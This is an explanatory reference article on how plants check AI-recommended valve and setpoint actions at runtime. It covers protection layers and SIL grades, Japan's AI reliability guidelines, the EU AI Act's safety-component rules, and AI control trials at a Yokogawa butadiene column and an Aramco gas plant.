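# Runtime checks on AI-recommended control actions in industrial plants, and the safety risks they cannot catch

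## How a plant is controlled and protected, and where an AI recommendation enters

Chemical plants, refineries and large cooling systems run mostly under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and computers compare the readings with targets and adjust valves and pumps to bring the readings back to target. Some operators now add an AI system that recommends new targets or valve positions to the people in the control room, or sets them directly. A runtime check tests the AI's output while the plant is running and can pass, change or block it. How much safety the check adds depends on what the plant can measure, how fast things can go wrong, and which other protections remain if the check fails.

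Process safety engineers already had a vocabulary for these questions, much of it from IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for protective systems in process plants. IEC's *Functional Safety* (2003) is the first edition. A second edition replaced it in 2016, and BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British version of the second edition.

### From sensor to valve

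A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through the column, and a condenser at the top cools it back into liquid. The component that boils more easily collects at the top while the heavier one stays below. The plant has to hold the temperature partway up the column nearly constant to keep the separation right.

A single control loop can do this. A thermometer sends its reading to a controller, which compares it with a setpoint, the target value. The controller opens the steam valve a little if the column is too cold and closes it a little if the column is too hot. It is usually a PID controller, which corrects in proportion to the present error, the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change. The valve opening is a manipulated variable, a quantity that the control system can set directly. The column temperature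 is not, because the system can change it only by changing something else. An AI system can recommend a valve opening, or it can recommend a new temperature setpoint and leave the valve to the PID controller.

All loops of this kind, with their screens and operator controls, make up the control system. The IEC calls it the basic process control system and defines it as a system that makes the process run as desired but does not perform any safety function with a claimed safety integrity level, a reliability grade explained below.

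Safety functions of that grade belong to the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic units and valves. Suppose the condenser loses its cooling water. Vapour keeps rising but no longer condenses, so the pressure climbs. When a second pressure sensor, wired to its own logic unit, detects that the pressure has crossed a fixed limit, the logic unit closes a valve that cuts off the steam. This protective action is called a trip.

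Many plants also call a trip an "interlock". Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes the two. A trip reacts once the plant has left its safe limits, while an interlock prevents an operator or the control system from taking an action that could start a hazard. Among established safeguards, an interlock in this narrower sense is the most similar to a runtime check on an AI output, because both act on the command before the plant responds.

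### The layers and their independence

*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of slides by a Honeywell safety engineer, uses a pressure vessel to show the order in which protections act. The vessel's maximum allowable working pressure is 5 bar, and the control system holds it at 3 bar. At 3.5 bar an alarm sounds and an operator should respond. At 3.75 bar the safety instrumented system trips and closes a shutdown valve. At 4.0 bar a relief valve releases the excess pressure mechanically, without software. If all of these fail and the vessel ruptures, dikes, drains and fire walls limit how far the release spreads, and then the emergency services respond.

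Engineers call each of these a protection layer, and they estimate the remaining risk by multiplication. Goteti assumes that the pressure controller fails once in ten years, that the trip and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands, and that any release ignites. That gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 explosions a year, or one in 100,000 years, which just meets the example's target for an accident that kills one person. The calculation leaves out the alarm. Goteti puts it in the same controller whose failure starts the sequence, which would be reason enough to exclude it, since the alarm may well fail with the controller.

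The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The glossary of P2SAC, Purdue University's process safety centre, therefore defines an independent protection layer as one that works regardless of the initiating event or what the other layers have done. IEC asks designers to consider, for example, whether the same plugging could block both a relief valve and the sensors of the safety instrumented system. If one deposit blocked both in Goteti's vessel, the calculation would lose a factor of 0.01, and the estimate would rise from one explosion in 100,000 years to one in 1,000. Layers can also fail together because they share power supplies, cable routes or maintenance crews, all of which HSE lists.

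Sensors shared by the control system and the trip are a particular problem. If both read the same level gauge and it sticks, the control system overfills the vessel and the trip does not activate. IEC allows this only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

Protection layers also depend on equipment and human actions that a diagram tends to leave out. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) gives the example of a dike around a tank. The dike holds a leak from that tank, but if a pipeline keeps filling the tank after it overflows, the dike will overflow too unless someone notices and stops the flow. A relief valve likewise gives no protection if a worker has left the block valve beneath it closed.

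All of this must happen within the process safety time, which is the time between a dangerous deviation and the harmful event if nothing intervenes. According to Goteti, it must cover the delay before the plant reaches the trip limit, plus the response times of the sensor, the logic and the valve. A large valve that closes slowly can use up most of that time by itself. An operator who has to read an alarm, understand it and walk to a hand valve needs far longer, so on a fast process the alarm layer may provide no protection.

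### How reliable a safety function has to be

The safety integrity level, or SIL, grades a safety function by how often it fails when needed. The following ranges apply to functions that are rarely needed, which HSE takes to mean no more than once a year.

| Level | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
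| SIL 4 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The grade covers the whole chain from sensor to valve, and it depends on testing. A valve that has stood open for a year may have seized, and nobody will know until someone tries to close it. The average probability of failure is roughly the rate of hidden dangerous failures times the interval between tests, divided by two. Goteti applies this to a chain with an ordinary shutdown valve that fails dangerously once in ten years. With yearly tests, the valve, the least sophisticated part of the chain, contributes 0.05, the sensor 0.005 and the logic unit 0.0005. The total of 0.0555 meets only SIL 1, but the vessel needs SIL 2. Monthly tests bring the total for the same hardware below 0.005, well inside SIL 2, and almost all of the improvement comes from the valve.

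People and ordinary control systems score much lower. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action about once in ten demands, and accepts one in 100 only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Goteti puts the chance of failure under stress between one in two and certainty. IEC lets a control system not built to the safety standards reduce risk by a factor of less than ten, and warns designers that the control system may itself have caused the problem. Kenexis, a consultancy that runs a podcast on the standard, describes a ceiling of ten in the second edition too. The same ceiling applies to a runtime check on AI recommendations if the check is only more code in the control system, however good the code is.

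### Where the AI comes in

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels of control in large plants. At the top, an optimiser calculates the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. Below it, a supervisory controller steers the plant towards that point, and at the bottom, PID loops adjust the valves within seconds. Machine learning can support or replace any of the three.

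The supervisory level usually belongs to model predictive control, an established technique that already does much of what people now hope to get from AI. At each step it solves an optimisation problem. Leaving out weights and secondary variables, the problem is:

minimise, over the moves u₀ … u_N−1, the sum of ‖x̂ − x_s‖ + ‖u − u_s‖ over the next N steps

subject to:
- x̂₀ = the plant's present state
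- each next x̂ = what the plant model predicts from the current x̂ and u
- every x̂ and every u stays within its limits

Here x̂ is the predicted state of the plant (temperatures, pressures, compositions), u stands for the manipulated variables, and x_s and u_s are their desired values. The controller applies only the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Limits on pressure or temperature are part of the problem, so the controller rejects any plan it predicts will break them.

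Himmel and colleagues distinguish two ways of using machine learning here. In one, a trained model supplies the prediction and the optimisation stays the same, so an engineer can still inspect the written limits. In the other, a trained function replaces the controller and computes each control move directly from measurements. Unless its designers add explicit limits, this function respects the plant's limits only as far as it learned to in training. The same is true of a language model that reads plant data and proposes setpoints.

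Model predictive control shouldn't be trusted blindly either, because its constraints are only as good as its model and measurements. It is part of the control system and gets no more safety credit than the rest of that system. But an engineer can examine the trajectory it predicted to find out which assumption was wrong, whereas a learned controller may not produce a predicted trajectory.

Training data are a further problem. Himmel and colleagues point out that a plant's historical records often no longer describe it, because equipment fouls and ages and engineers modify the plant. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) lists such drift, missing data and changes in the software that feeds the AI among the difficulties that arise in operation even when an AI system has met the safety standards. A test before installation cannot cover later changes to the plant,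 which is the basic reason to check outputs at runtime.

An AI output can reach the valve in two ways. In advisory mode, an operator decides on each recommendation. In closed loop, the plant applies the output without that decision, though an operator may still be able to switch the AI off. The operator in advisory mode can stop a poor recommendation, but may miss it more often than HSE's figure of one failure in ten. That figure is for an operator who answers a clear alarm with a known procedure, whereas a poor recommendation comes with no alarm and probably looks much like the good ones before it.

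Myklebust and colleagues show an arrangement that works in either mode, adapted from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. A separate component checks whether the AI's outputs are within a safe domain. If they aren't, the component restricts them or switches to a simpler backup. Japanese guidance calls a separate layer of this kind an "external safety mechanism". The diagram by Myklebust and colleagues places the AI inside a safety function, which they expect only in rare cases, but the same structure can be used with an AI in the control system.

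### Two kinds of check

The meaning of "outside the safe domain" depends on the type of check. A range check compares the AI output only with fixed limits on its value, step or rate of change. An effect check predicts how the output will affect the plant and evaluates the predicted state.

Take the distillation column on a hot afternoon, with the condenser already working as hard as it can. The AI recommends opening the steam valve slightly. The new opening is within the permitted range and the step is small, so a range check passes it. An effect check starts from the present pressure and the cooling still available, predicts that the extra vapour will drive the column into a trip, and blocks the move. (A safety filter, a more elaborate effect check, would replace the move with the nearest one it can show to be safe.)

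Range checks can also block necessary actions. If the pressure is already rising, the right response may be to cut the steam sharply, which a limit on step size would prevent the AI from doing. But a range check is simple enough to test completely, and it keeps working when the plant no longer matches any model of it. An effect check needs a model and a correct reading of the plant's present state, and errors in either can make the check wrong.

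Either kind may have to work far more often than an ordinary trip. If an AI proposes something unsafe every week, the check that catches it is used too often for the table of failures per demand to apply. IEC would normally grade such a function by its dangerous failures per hour.

### Five conditions for an always-effective countermeasure

An always-effective countermeasure is an automatic measure that works every time the plant needs it, without a person having to notice or act. No device fully meets this definition, since even SIL 4 hardware sometimes fails. But the SIL calculation counts only random hardware failures, as Goteti notes, and engineers have no comparable calculation for a wrong specification or a faulty design. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a measure could work at all in a given accident before asking how reliable its parts are.

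Five conditions settle that first question. The list was written for this reference to compare the cases in later sections, and does not come from any standard. It overlaps with Dowell's rule that a layer must "Detect, Decide, Deflect" and be big, strong, fast and smart enough to do so. If a condition fails, the risk needs operational monitoring, which is continuing observation by operators, engineers and inspectors.

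1. The plant can measure the hazard online. A trip on high pressure needs a pressure reading. If the danger is a slow chemical change or a thinning pipe wall that no installed instrument measures, neither a trip nor a runtime check has anything to act on.

2. The instrument works, and it is independent of the AI's inputs. Dowell describes a level trip that cannot detect the upset because someone has closed the small valve between vessel and transmitter, or because the connection has plugged. With AI there is a second danger. If the AI and the check read the same faulty sensor, the AI makes a bad recommendation and the check approves it for the same reason.

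3. Detection and action fit within the process safety time. For a check that runs at fixed intervals, the wait until the next run counts too. A check every five minutes is useless against a deviation that turns dangerous in two.

4. A safe action exists from the present state. Shutting off the steam usually leaves a column safer, but some processes have no such resting place. IEC notes that in some situations a safe state lasts only as long as something keeps controlling the process. A reaction that makes its own heat may need emergency cooling or an injected inhibitor, and HSE warns that active measures like these depend heavily on power and other utilities. Blocking an AI output does not help much if the previous setting has also become dangerous.

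5. Nobody has disabled the measure. Maintenance staff bypass trips in order to test them, and sometimes forget to restore them. HSE therefore expects plants to control access to software functions and to manage changes, alongside periodic tests for hidden faults. Dowell's own judgement, from experience rather than a survey, is that very few existing SIL 2 and SIL 3 functions deliver more than SIL 1 protection, because their design and maintenance do not address human errors such as a closed valve or a forgotten bypass.

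## What the rules require of a check on AI outputs

The five conditions above come from no standard, so they don't establish what a plant owner is required to do. Few rules deal directly with checks on an AI system's recommendations for running a chemical plant. The most detailed official text is the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which Japan's industry ministry, labour ministry and fire agency issued together. The guidelines set a required level of reliability for the AI and lower that level by one step if a suitable check backs up the AI. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but most chemical-plant optimisers probably fall outside its strictest category.

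The ministries published the first edition of the guidelines in November 2020 and the second, which still appears to be current, in March 2021. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition clarifies how the assessment fits with established hazard studies and adds seven practical examples, supplied by companies including ENEOS and Yokogawa. The covering notice to local fire authorities, the agency's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), is advisory, so the guidelines do not bind a plant owner as a statute would.

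Plant owners had told the ministries why they needed such a text. One said it would leave only non-critical equipment to AI until someone had properly assessed the AI's reliability, but added that such unimportant equipment might not need the maintenance at all.

The Liaison Council's guidelines cover only wrong judgements by the trained software, not hardware faults, ordinary software, staff procedures or cyber security. The council points out that a plant that follows every step has not shown that the whole installation is safe.

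### The AI, the mechanism around it and the trips

The guidelines divide the installation into three parts. The machine-learning component is the trained software, such as an optimiser that recommends setpoints.

The external safety mechanism is software or hardware that monitors the component's output and limits or overwrites it when necessary. The Liaison Council lists two such cases, when the output leaves a certain range and when it conflicts with another system's output. The mechanism has to operate at all times, whether or not a person also reviews the output. Engineers must also be able to show that it is safe enough using the established functional safety methods in IEC 61511 and the more general IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in any industry. In practice, this rules out using a second trained model as the check, such as a language model that reviews another language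 model's recommendations. The council also thought it difficult to gain reliability by combining several machine-learning components.

Trips and alarms are the remaining part. They keep the plant safe regardless of what the AI receives, computes or recommends. Suppose the AI on the distillation column recommends opening the steam valve to 80 per cent when the permitted maximum is 70. The external safety mechanism lowers the setting to 70 before the command reaches the valve. If the pressure still climbs to the trip limit, the trip shuts off the steam, as it would in a plant without AI.

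The definition does not require the mechanism to predict anything, so a range check can satisfy it. In the council's example of an optimiser, the mechanism checks whether the equipment's current condition has reached a dangerous level and monitors the recommended parameters. If it compares those parameters only with fixed limits, it will allow the extra steam on the hot afternoon described earlier. An effect check could also satisfy the definition, provided engineers can assess its plant model by the established methods, but the plant would get no extra credit for the additional work.

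The guidelines are also rather loose about independence. If the mechanism is software, its designers have to pay special attention to keeping it independent of the AI. A diagram shows separate inputs to the AI, the mechanism and the trips, but these can all come from the same thermometer, so a plant owner has to specify separate instruments.

### Setting the level

The care a developer must take over the AI depends on its AI safety level (AISL). The Liaison Council took this scale, which has the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, from a general guideline by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). Level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the lower levels all correspond to "no SIL". The lower levels exist because machine learning, unlike conventional software, has no established quality controls. A higher level can mean stricter requirements for the model's training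 data, testing and maintenance. Level 0 still requires ordinary quality control.

A plant can read the level from a table if it doesn't need a full SIL assessment. Equipment outside the functional-safety standards doesn't need one. Other equipment can qualify for the table after a hazard study such as a HAZOP, in which a team asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure in the process deviated. It qualifies if the team finds that the AI neither causes a dangerous sequence of events nor passes one on, or if other safety systems of proven reliability protect the plant whatever the AI does.

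The rows of the table give the worst harm a wrong output could cause, whether injury or direct damage. The columns give the role people play.

| Worst harm from a wrong output | AI output applied directly | AI decides, a person confirms | AI informs, a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: death, disabling injury, many serious injuries, or damage of at least 100 million yen | full SIL assessment | full SIL assessment | full SIL assessment |
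| II: injury that needs medical attention, or damage of at least 10 million yen | full SIL assessment | full SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| III: scratches at most, or damage below 10 million yen | full SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| III′: as III, but the people at risk can easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| IV: no injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is based on a high probability of harm in every case, so it is stricter than a method that relaxes the requirements for rare events.

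In one case from the guidelines, a refinery switches from one crude oil to another roughly once every three days. Each time, an experienced operator has to adjust more than ten parameters over about half a day, and a mistake can damage equipment. Chiyoda Corporation's AI shows the operator the best parameters as the switch proceeds. Suppose a refinery estimates that a wrong recommendation would at worst cause 30 million yen in damage and no serious injuries, which is severity II. The operator checks each recommendation against the instruments and personal experience before deciding, so the last column applies and the level is 0.2. If the refinery adds an external safety mechanism that runs constantly and is designed using a SIL assessment, the level drops one step to 0.1.

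If the AI sets the parameters directly, the system is closed loop, and the table has no number for closed loop at severity II. The one-step reduction is available only where the table has a number, so the refinery has to carry out a full SIL assessment of its safety systems, even if its mechanism is excellent. The same is true if the AI makes the decision and the operator merely confirms it.

The difference between informing an operator and deciding subject to confirmation is hard to see in a control room, because both arrangements may show the same temperature above the same button. The council puts optimisers in the last column because it assumes that operators judge the recommended parameters for themselves. If operators start pressing the button without checking the recommendations after six months of good ones, the refinery has in effect moved to the middle column, even though its software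 has not changed, and level 0.2 no longer covers what it is doing. An assessment made before start-up cannot detect this change, so someone has to watch for it during operation.

Independent trips can lower the requirement much further than the mechanism can. The refinery may take them into account when it estimates the worst harm, provided that functional-safety methods confirm their reliability. If a trip would shut down the heating furnace before a wrong recommendation could injure anyone or break anything, the harm falls to severity IV and the level to 0, even in closed loop. (This leaves aside lost production, which the refinery may choose not to count.)

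It makes sense to give more credit to the trips, since they do not depend on the AI, but only for dangers they can detect. For any other danger, the refinery should leave the severity unchanged.

### When machine learning carries part of a safety function

In a full assessment, engineers assess the plant's safety systems together and assign the machine-learning component its share of the protection. If that share is SIL 1, the component's level is 1. If the component needs no SIL, the table still applies, with 0.2 used wherever it gives no number.

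The Liaison Council prohibits any share of SIL 2 or higher. Designers who get that result have to rearrange the installation, for instance by giving the task to an ordinary trip, and then repeat the whole assessment.

The council justifies the ban by citing the state of international discussion in March 2021 and the high risk to safety, but it gives no failure data. It promises to follow the discussion in later revisions.

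A stronger reason is the amount of testing required. SIL 2 allows at most one failure in 100 demands. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 300 correct responses in a row, because a component that fails once in 100 demands would still achieve such a run about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For the weakest SIL 1 function, which may fail once in ten demands, 29 in a row are enough. The test demands must also resemble real emergencies, and a well-run plant has few of those on record. The count restarts after each retraining, because the new model may fail where the old one did not.

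Engineers usually certify conventional software by the techniques used to develop it, rather than by counting failures. IEC 61508 prescribes these techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), because a program's failure probability is so hard to establish. But the techniques work best on programs that people wrote and can inspect line by line, so they are less suited to trained models.

The ban hardly affects an optimiser in the ordinary control system, which has no SIL, but it matters more for the checks. In Japan, an effect check that relies on a trained model to predict the column's pressure could not perform a SIL 2 function. Reaching level 1 would not qualify it for SIL 1 either, because SIL 1 requires conformity with IEC 61508.

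### What the one-step reduction rests on

The Liaison Council justifies the one-step reduction on the principle that a plant can demand less of the AI if a mechanism properly monitors and corrects the AI's outputs. The Council gives no measurements of how many wrong outputs such mechanisms stop.

The steps have no fixed size. Going from SIL 1 to SIL 2 cuts the permitted failures by a factor of ten. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 has no such meaning, because the decimals only put the levels in order. Nobody can therefore test the reduction as it stands. It is still possible to work out what would have to be true for it to be safe. Let r₀.₂ be the rate at which an AI developed to level 0.2 makes harmful recommendations, r₀.₁ the rate for an AI developed to the less demanding level 0.1, and c the share of harmful recommendations that the mechanism stops. The plant is no worse off with the lower level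 and the mechanism if

r₀.₁ × (1 − c) ≤ r₀.₂

If the less demanding requirements double the rate of harmful recommendations, the mechanism has to stop at least half of them, or at least two thirds if the rate triples.

Whether it can do so depends on the kind of error. A range check stops almost every absurd value, such as a steam flow three times the normal maximum, but a developer would probably find those in testing, even at level 0.1. Errors that survive testing are more likely to be plausible values at the wrong moment, like the extra steam on the hot afternoon. The range check's c is close to zero for these errors, while an effect check with a good plant model might stop most of them. The guidelines give both checks the same single step.

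The council assumes that developers train optimisers partly in a simulator, because a real plant seldom runs near its upper limits and so yields little data there. Training can make matters worse if engineers use the same simulator to set the check's limits, or as the check's plant model, because the AI and the check will then share its errors. The formula still holds, but c will be lowest where the plant has the least margin.

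The rule has some merits. The reduction never applies where the table requires a full SIL assessment, so it can't by itself allow the use of an AI whose error could kill someone. Even a very good mechanism lowers the safety level by only one step. Developers must also build to the stricter of two levels, one for safety and one for performance, so if a contract already requires high performance from the optimiser, a lower safety level may not change how they train and test it.

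The reduction is probably a reasonable convention for an industry that had no rule before, but it is weak evidence about any particular plant. An owner who wants better evidence could run recorded and simulated harmful recommendations through the mechanism and count how many get past it. This would give an estimate of c for that plant, at least for the kinds of error the testers thought to include.

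### Checking the AI again after start-up

Because plants drift away from the AI's training data over time, the Liaison Council requires the quality reached at start-up to last throughout operation. The plant has to decide in advance how often to update the model, or what will trigger an update, and how to test a new version before accepting it. During operation, staff recheck that the whole system meets its users' needs, that the AI's outputs are good enough, and that the data and model still meet the requirements.

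Product changes and maintenance are the most obvious reasons for a model to go out of date. For AI that detects early signs of abnormality, the council says staff should verify the model after every large repair and set the interval between other checks by how fast production ages the equipment. They should also watch for changes nearby, since removing a neighbouring unit can expose outdoor equipment to different sun and wind.

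All these duties concern the trained software. The council leaves the external safety mechanism to the functional-safety standards, whose periodic tests reveal a dead sensor or a seized valve. A limit that has become wrong is harder to find. Suppose engineers set the maximum steam flow when the condenser was clean, and two years later deposits have reduced the heat it can remove. The check still passes every hardware test but now allows too much steam. The council requires plants to manage the changes that come with introducing the AI, but it does not cover the methods. A sensible owner would review the check's limits, and any plant model it uses, on the same schedule as the AI.

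### International standards and security guidance

The nearest counterpart outside Japan is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the source of the arrangement that Myklebust and colleagues adapted. The simpler backup in that arrangement fills a gap in the Japanese definition, which allows the mechanism to stop an output but doesn't specify what should control the plant next.

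A technical report describes methods and cannot set requirements, so a vendor's citation of TR 5469 is not evidence of compliance. ISO and IEC planned the TS 22440 series to go further, since a technical specification can contain requirements. Plant owners still need to apply IEC 61511 to the trips and the rest of the safety instrumented system, however they handle the AI.

The Japanese guidelines leave out cybersecurity. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies address it in their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The guidance advises owners to keep people overseeing the AI and to prepare for its failure. Security also matters for runtime checks, because if the AI and its check run on the same server, an attacker who can alter the AI's inputs may also be able to alter the check's limits.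 A functional-safety assessment that considers only accidental faults would miss this weakness.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a plant optimiser

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together in a marked-up version of the Act.

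For industrial plants, much depends on the term "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The amendment excludes AI systems used solely for purposes such as the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation. It also provides that any such system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

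Suppose an AI sets the column's steam flow to save energy, so its purpose is performance. If it opens the steam too far while cooling is short, the pressure rises, and only the trip and the relief valve can then prevent a rupture. An assessor who ignores those protections will conclude that the AI's failure endangers people, but one who counts them may disagree. The wording does not settle which is right. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union stress in the preamble that the provider determines a system's intended purpose, which favours a narrow reading. But a preamble cannot override an article, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the word "optimisation" alone.

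Unlike the optimiser, the runtime check is meant to prevent harm, which fits the definition of a safety component. A check that only compares values with fixed limits is probably not AI under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs. An effect check, which uses a trained plant model to predict what an action will do, probably is. A vendor's learned check might therefore count as an AI safety component even if the optimiser it guards does not.

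Even a safety component is not automatically high-risk. One way an AI system can qualify is under Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require third-party assessment. This will seldom apply to an optimiser, which is usually supplied as software for a control system the owner already runs, not as part of a machine or vessel awaiting certification.

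The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses. As adopted in 2024, it includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include chemical production or oil refining, so an optimiser in a chemical plant is probably not high-risk under the Act, even if its failure could injure people. The classification is less clear for an AI that runs a district heating network or the cooling of a large data centre. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and these may help with borderline cases.

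Under the Omnibus, the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules. This could affect a compressor sold with a built-in AI safety component.

### Duties and dates under the Act

If a system counts as high-risk, its provider must manage its risks throughout its life. In Osborne Clarke's version of the Act, the provider must first remove or reduce risks by design as far as is technically feasible, then, where appropriate, add measures to control those that remain. A runtime check would be one such measure, but the Act's article on risk management does not specifically require one or specify how it should work, and it has no counterpart to the Japanese table. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen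 beforehand.

The 2024 Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, disregard their output and stop them. Deployers, in this case plant owners, must assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system in operation, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These duties suit advisory mode, where an operator has time to decide. When a process can become dangerous within two minutes of a bad closed-loop move, being able to stop the AI helps only if someone is already watching the right screen, so the owner would also need an automatic check.

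Providers must also monitor the systems they have sold, collecting and reviewing experience from their use to spot any need for correction. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union dropped the plan for a binding template for this work and instead required the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. For an optimiser, useful records would include how often the check blocked an output and how often a trip followed an output the check had passed.

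None of the high-risk requirements applies yet, because the Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The two new provisions on optimisation and dangerous failures also start on 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. If so, providers of Annex III systems will have only the general definition of a safety component to work from for the first eight months.

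Under a further concession, a provider that lawfully sold or installed at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep supplying that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. In the preamble, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union do not explain whether retraining counts as a significant change. A plant optimiser's model has to follow changes in the plant, so a provider that fears losing the exemption has a reason to leave an outdated model in place.

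## Limits on value, step and rate in plants that AI already controls

Several chemical plants and refineries now let an AI system move valves without an operator's approval. Their owners and suppliers have published little about the safeguards, mostly describing a permitted range for the AI's output and the plants' existing trips. The fullest record of such limits in use comes from a smaller Korean test plant that supplies very dry air, where two researchers logged every command that language models sent to it.

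### A butadiene column in Japan

At Yokkaichi, the Japanese company JSR used distillation to separate butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The liquid in the column had to stay close to a target level, and JSR wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature upset this balance. Neither PID loops nor model predictive control controlled the column well enough, so operators set two valves by hand.

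Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, proposed giving the two valves to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The software tries moves in a simulator, receives a score for each result and learns to choose moves that score well. Yokogawa had developed its algorithm, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor there, considers the scoring design the key to the method. A designer can deduct points for a dangerous liquid level, but the deduction cannot block a bad move in the running plant.

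In the first design, the AI calculated energy-saving settings within a range that matched the equipment's safe operating specifications, and an operator decided from experience whether to use or block them. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), which includes this design as one of seven cases, lists the range as a required quality of the trained component. For the external safety mechanism, it gives only the generic example that it uses in nearly every case, so it does not specify which software enforced the range. If the AI's own software enforced it, a fault or a bad update there could produce a wrong output and remove the limit on it at the same time.

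The case is also not an independent test of the Japanese guidelines. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a Yokogawa manager and a JSR manager who set up the project had served together on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

Operators began by typing the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves. Yokogawa (2022) reports that before the AI was given direct control, engineers ran it on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data to see whether the product stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions.

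The AI controlled the valves in closed loop for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, while the operators essentially only monitored it. For safety, the companies relied on the plant's existing interlocks and other protective functions, and had a plan for an AI malfunction. The emergency shutdown and fire protection systems kept their usual roles. The announcement gives no limit on the size or speed of the AI's valve moves. This doesn't prove that the plant had none, and the range from the 2021 design may well have stayed in force.

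According to PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), Yokogawa's AI runs on a separate station above the control system and exchanges data with it through OPC, a standard protocol for industrial equipment. The control system can therefore apply the limits to each value as it arrives, using code that a fault in the AI's station does not affect.

During the trial, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. Staff at the plant say the operators are now comfortable with it. A range check would probably not have flagged these moves, since a move can be strange to an experienced operator and still be within every limit.

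The staff also told Yokogawa they weren't worried, because they could always stop the AI and return to normal operation. But on this column, normal operation meant setting the two valves by hand, and people get less practice at that the longer the AI runs.

In March 2023 the companies announced that the plant would formally adopt the AI after almost a year of testing. By then JSR had sold the business to ENEOS, and it had become ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) and its customer reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant must be smaller. Neither company cites an independent measurement.

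They also reported that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa later said, however, that a new, more stable version started running in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. In that case, most of the year's good results came from the new version and are little evidence of how well an unchanged model controls a modified plant.

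The companies observed no problems during the test. That is encouraging, but even a full year without problems is weak evidence that dangerous moves are rare. If such moves occur at random and at a constant average rate, T years without one rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/T a year. That limit is about 31 dangerous moves a year for the 35-day trial and three a year for a full year. The pressure controller in Goteti's example failed once in ten years. An AI would have to run for about 30 years without a dangerous move to show, by operating experience alone, that it is as good.

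The existing trips make up for only some of this uncertainty, because a trip that has to act ten times as often will also fail ten times as often. Yokogawa advertises FKDPP as being as safe as conventional systems, partly on the grounds that it connects directly to existing control systems. That connection keeps the trips in place, but it doesn't show how often the AI will trigger them.

### The gas plant at Fadhili

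The same algorithm now controls a unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia that removes acid gases, typically carbon dioxide and the poisonous hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa (2025) says that several coordinated AI agents control the unit directly.

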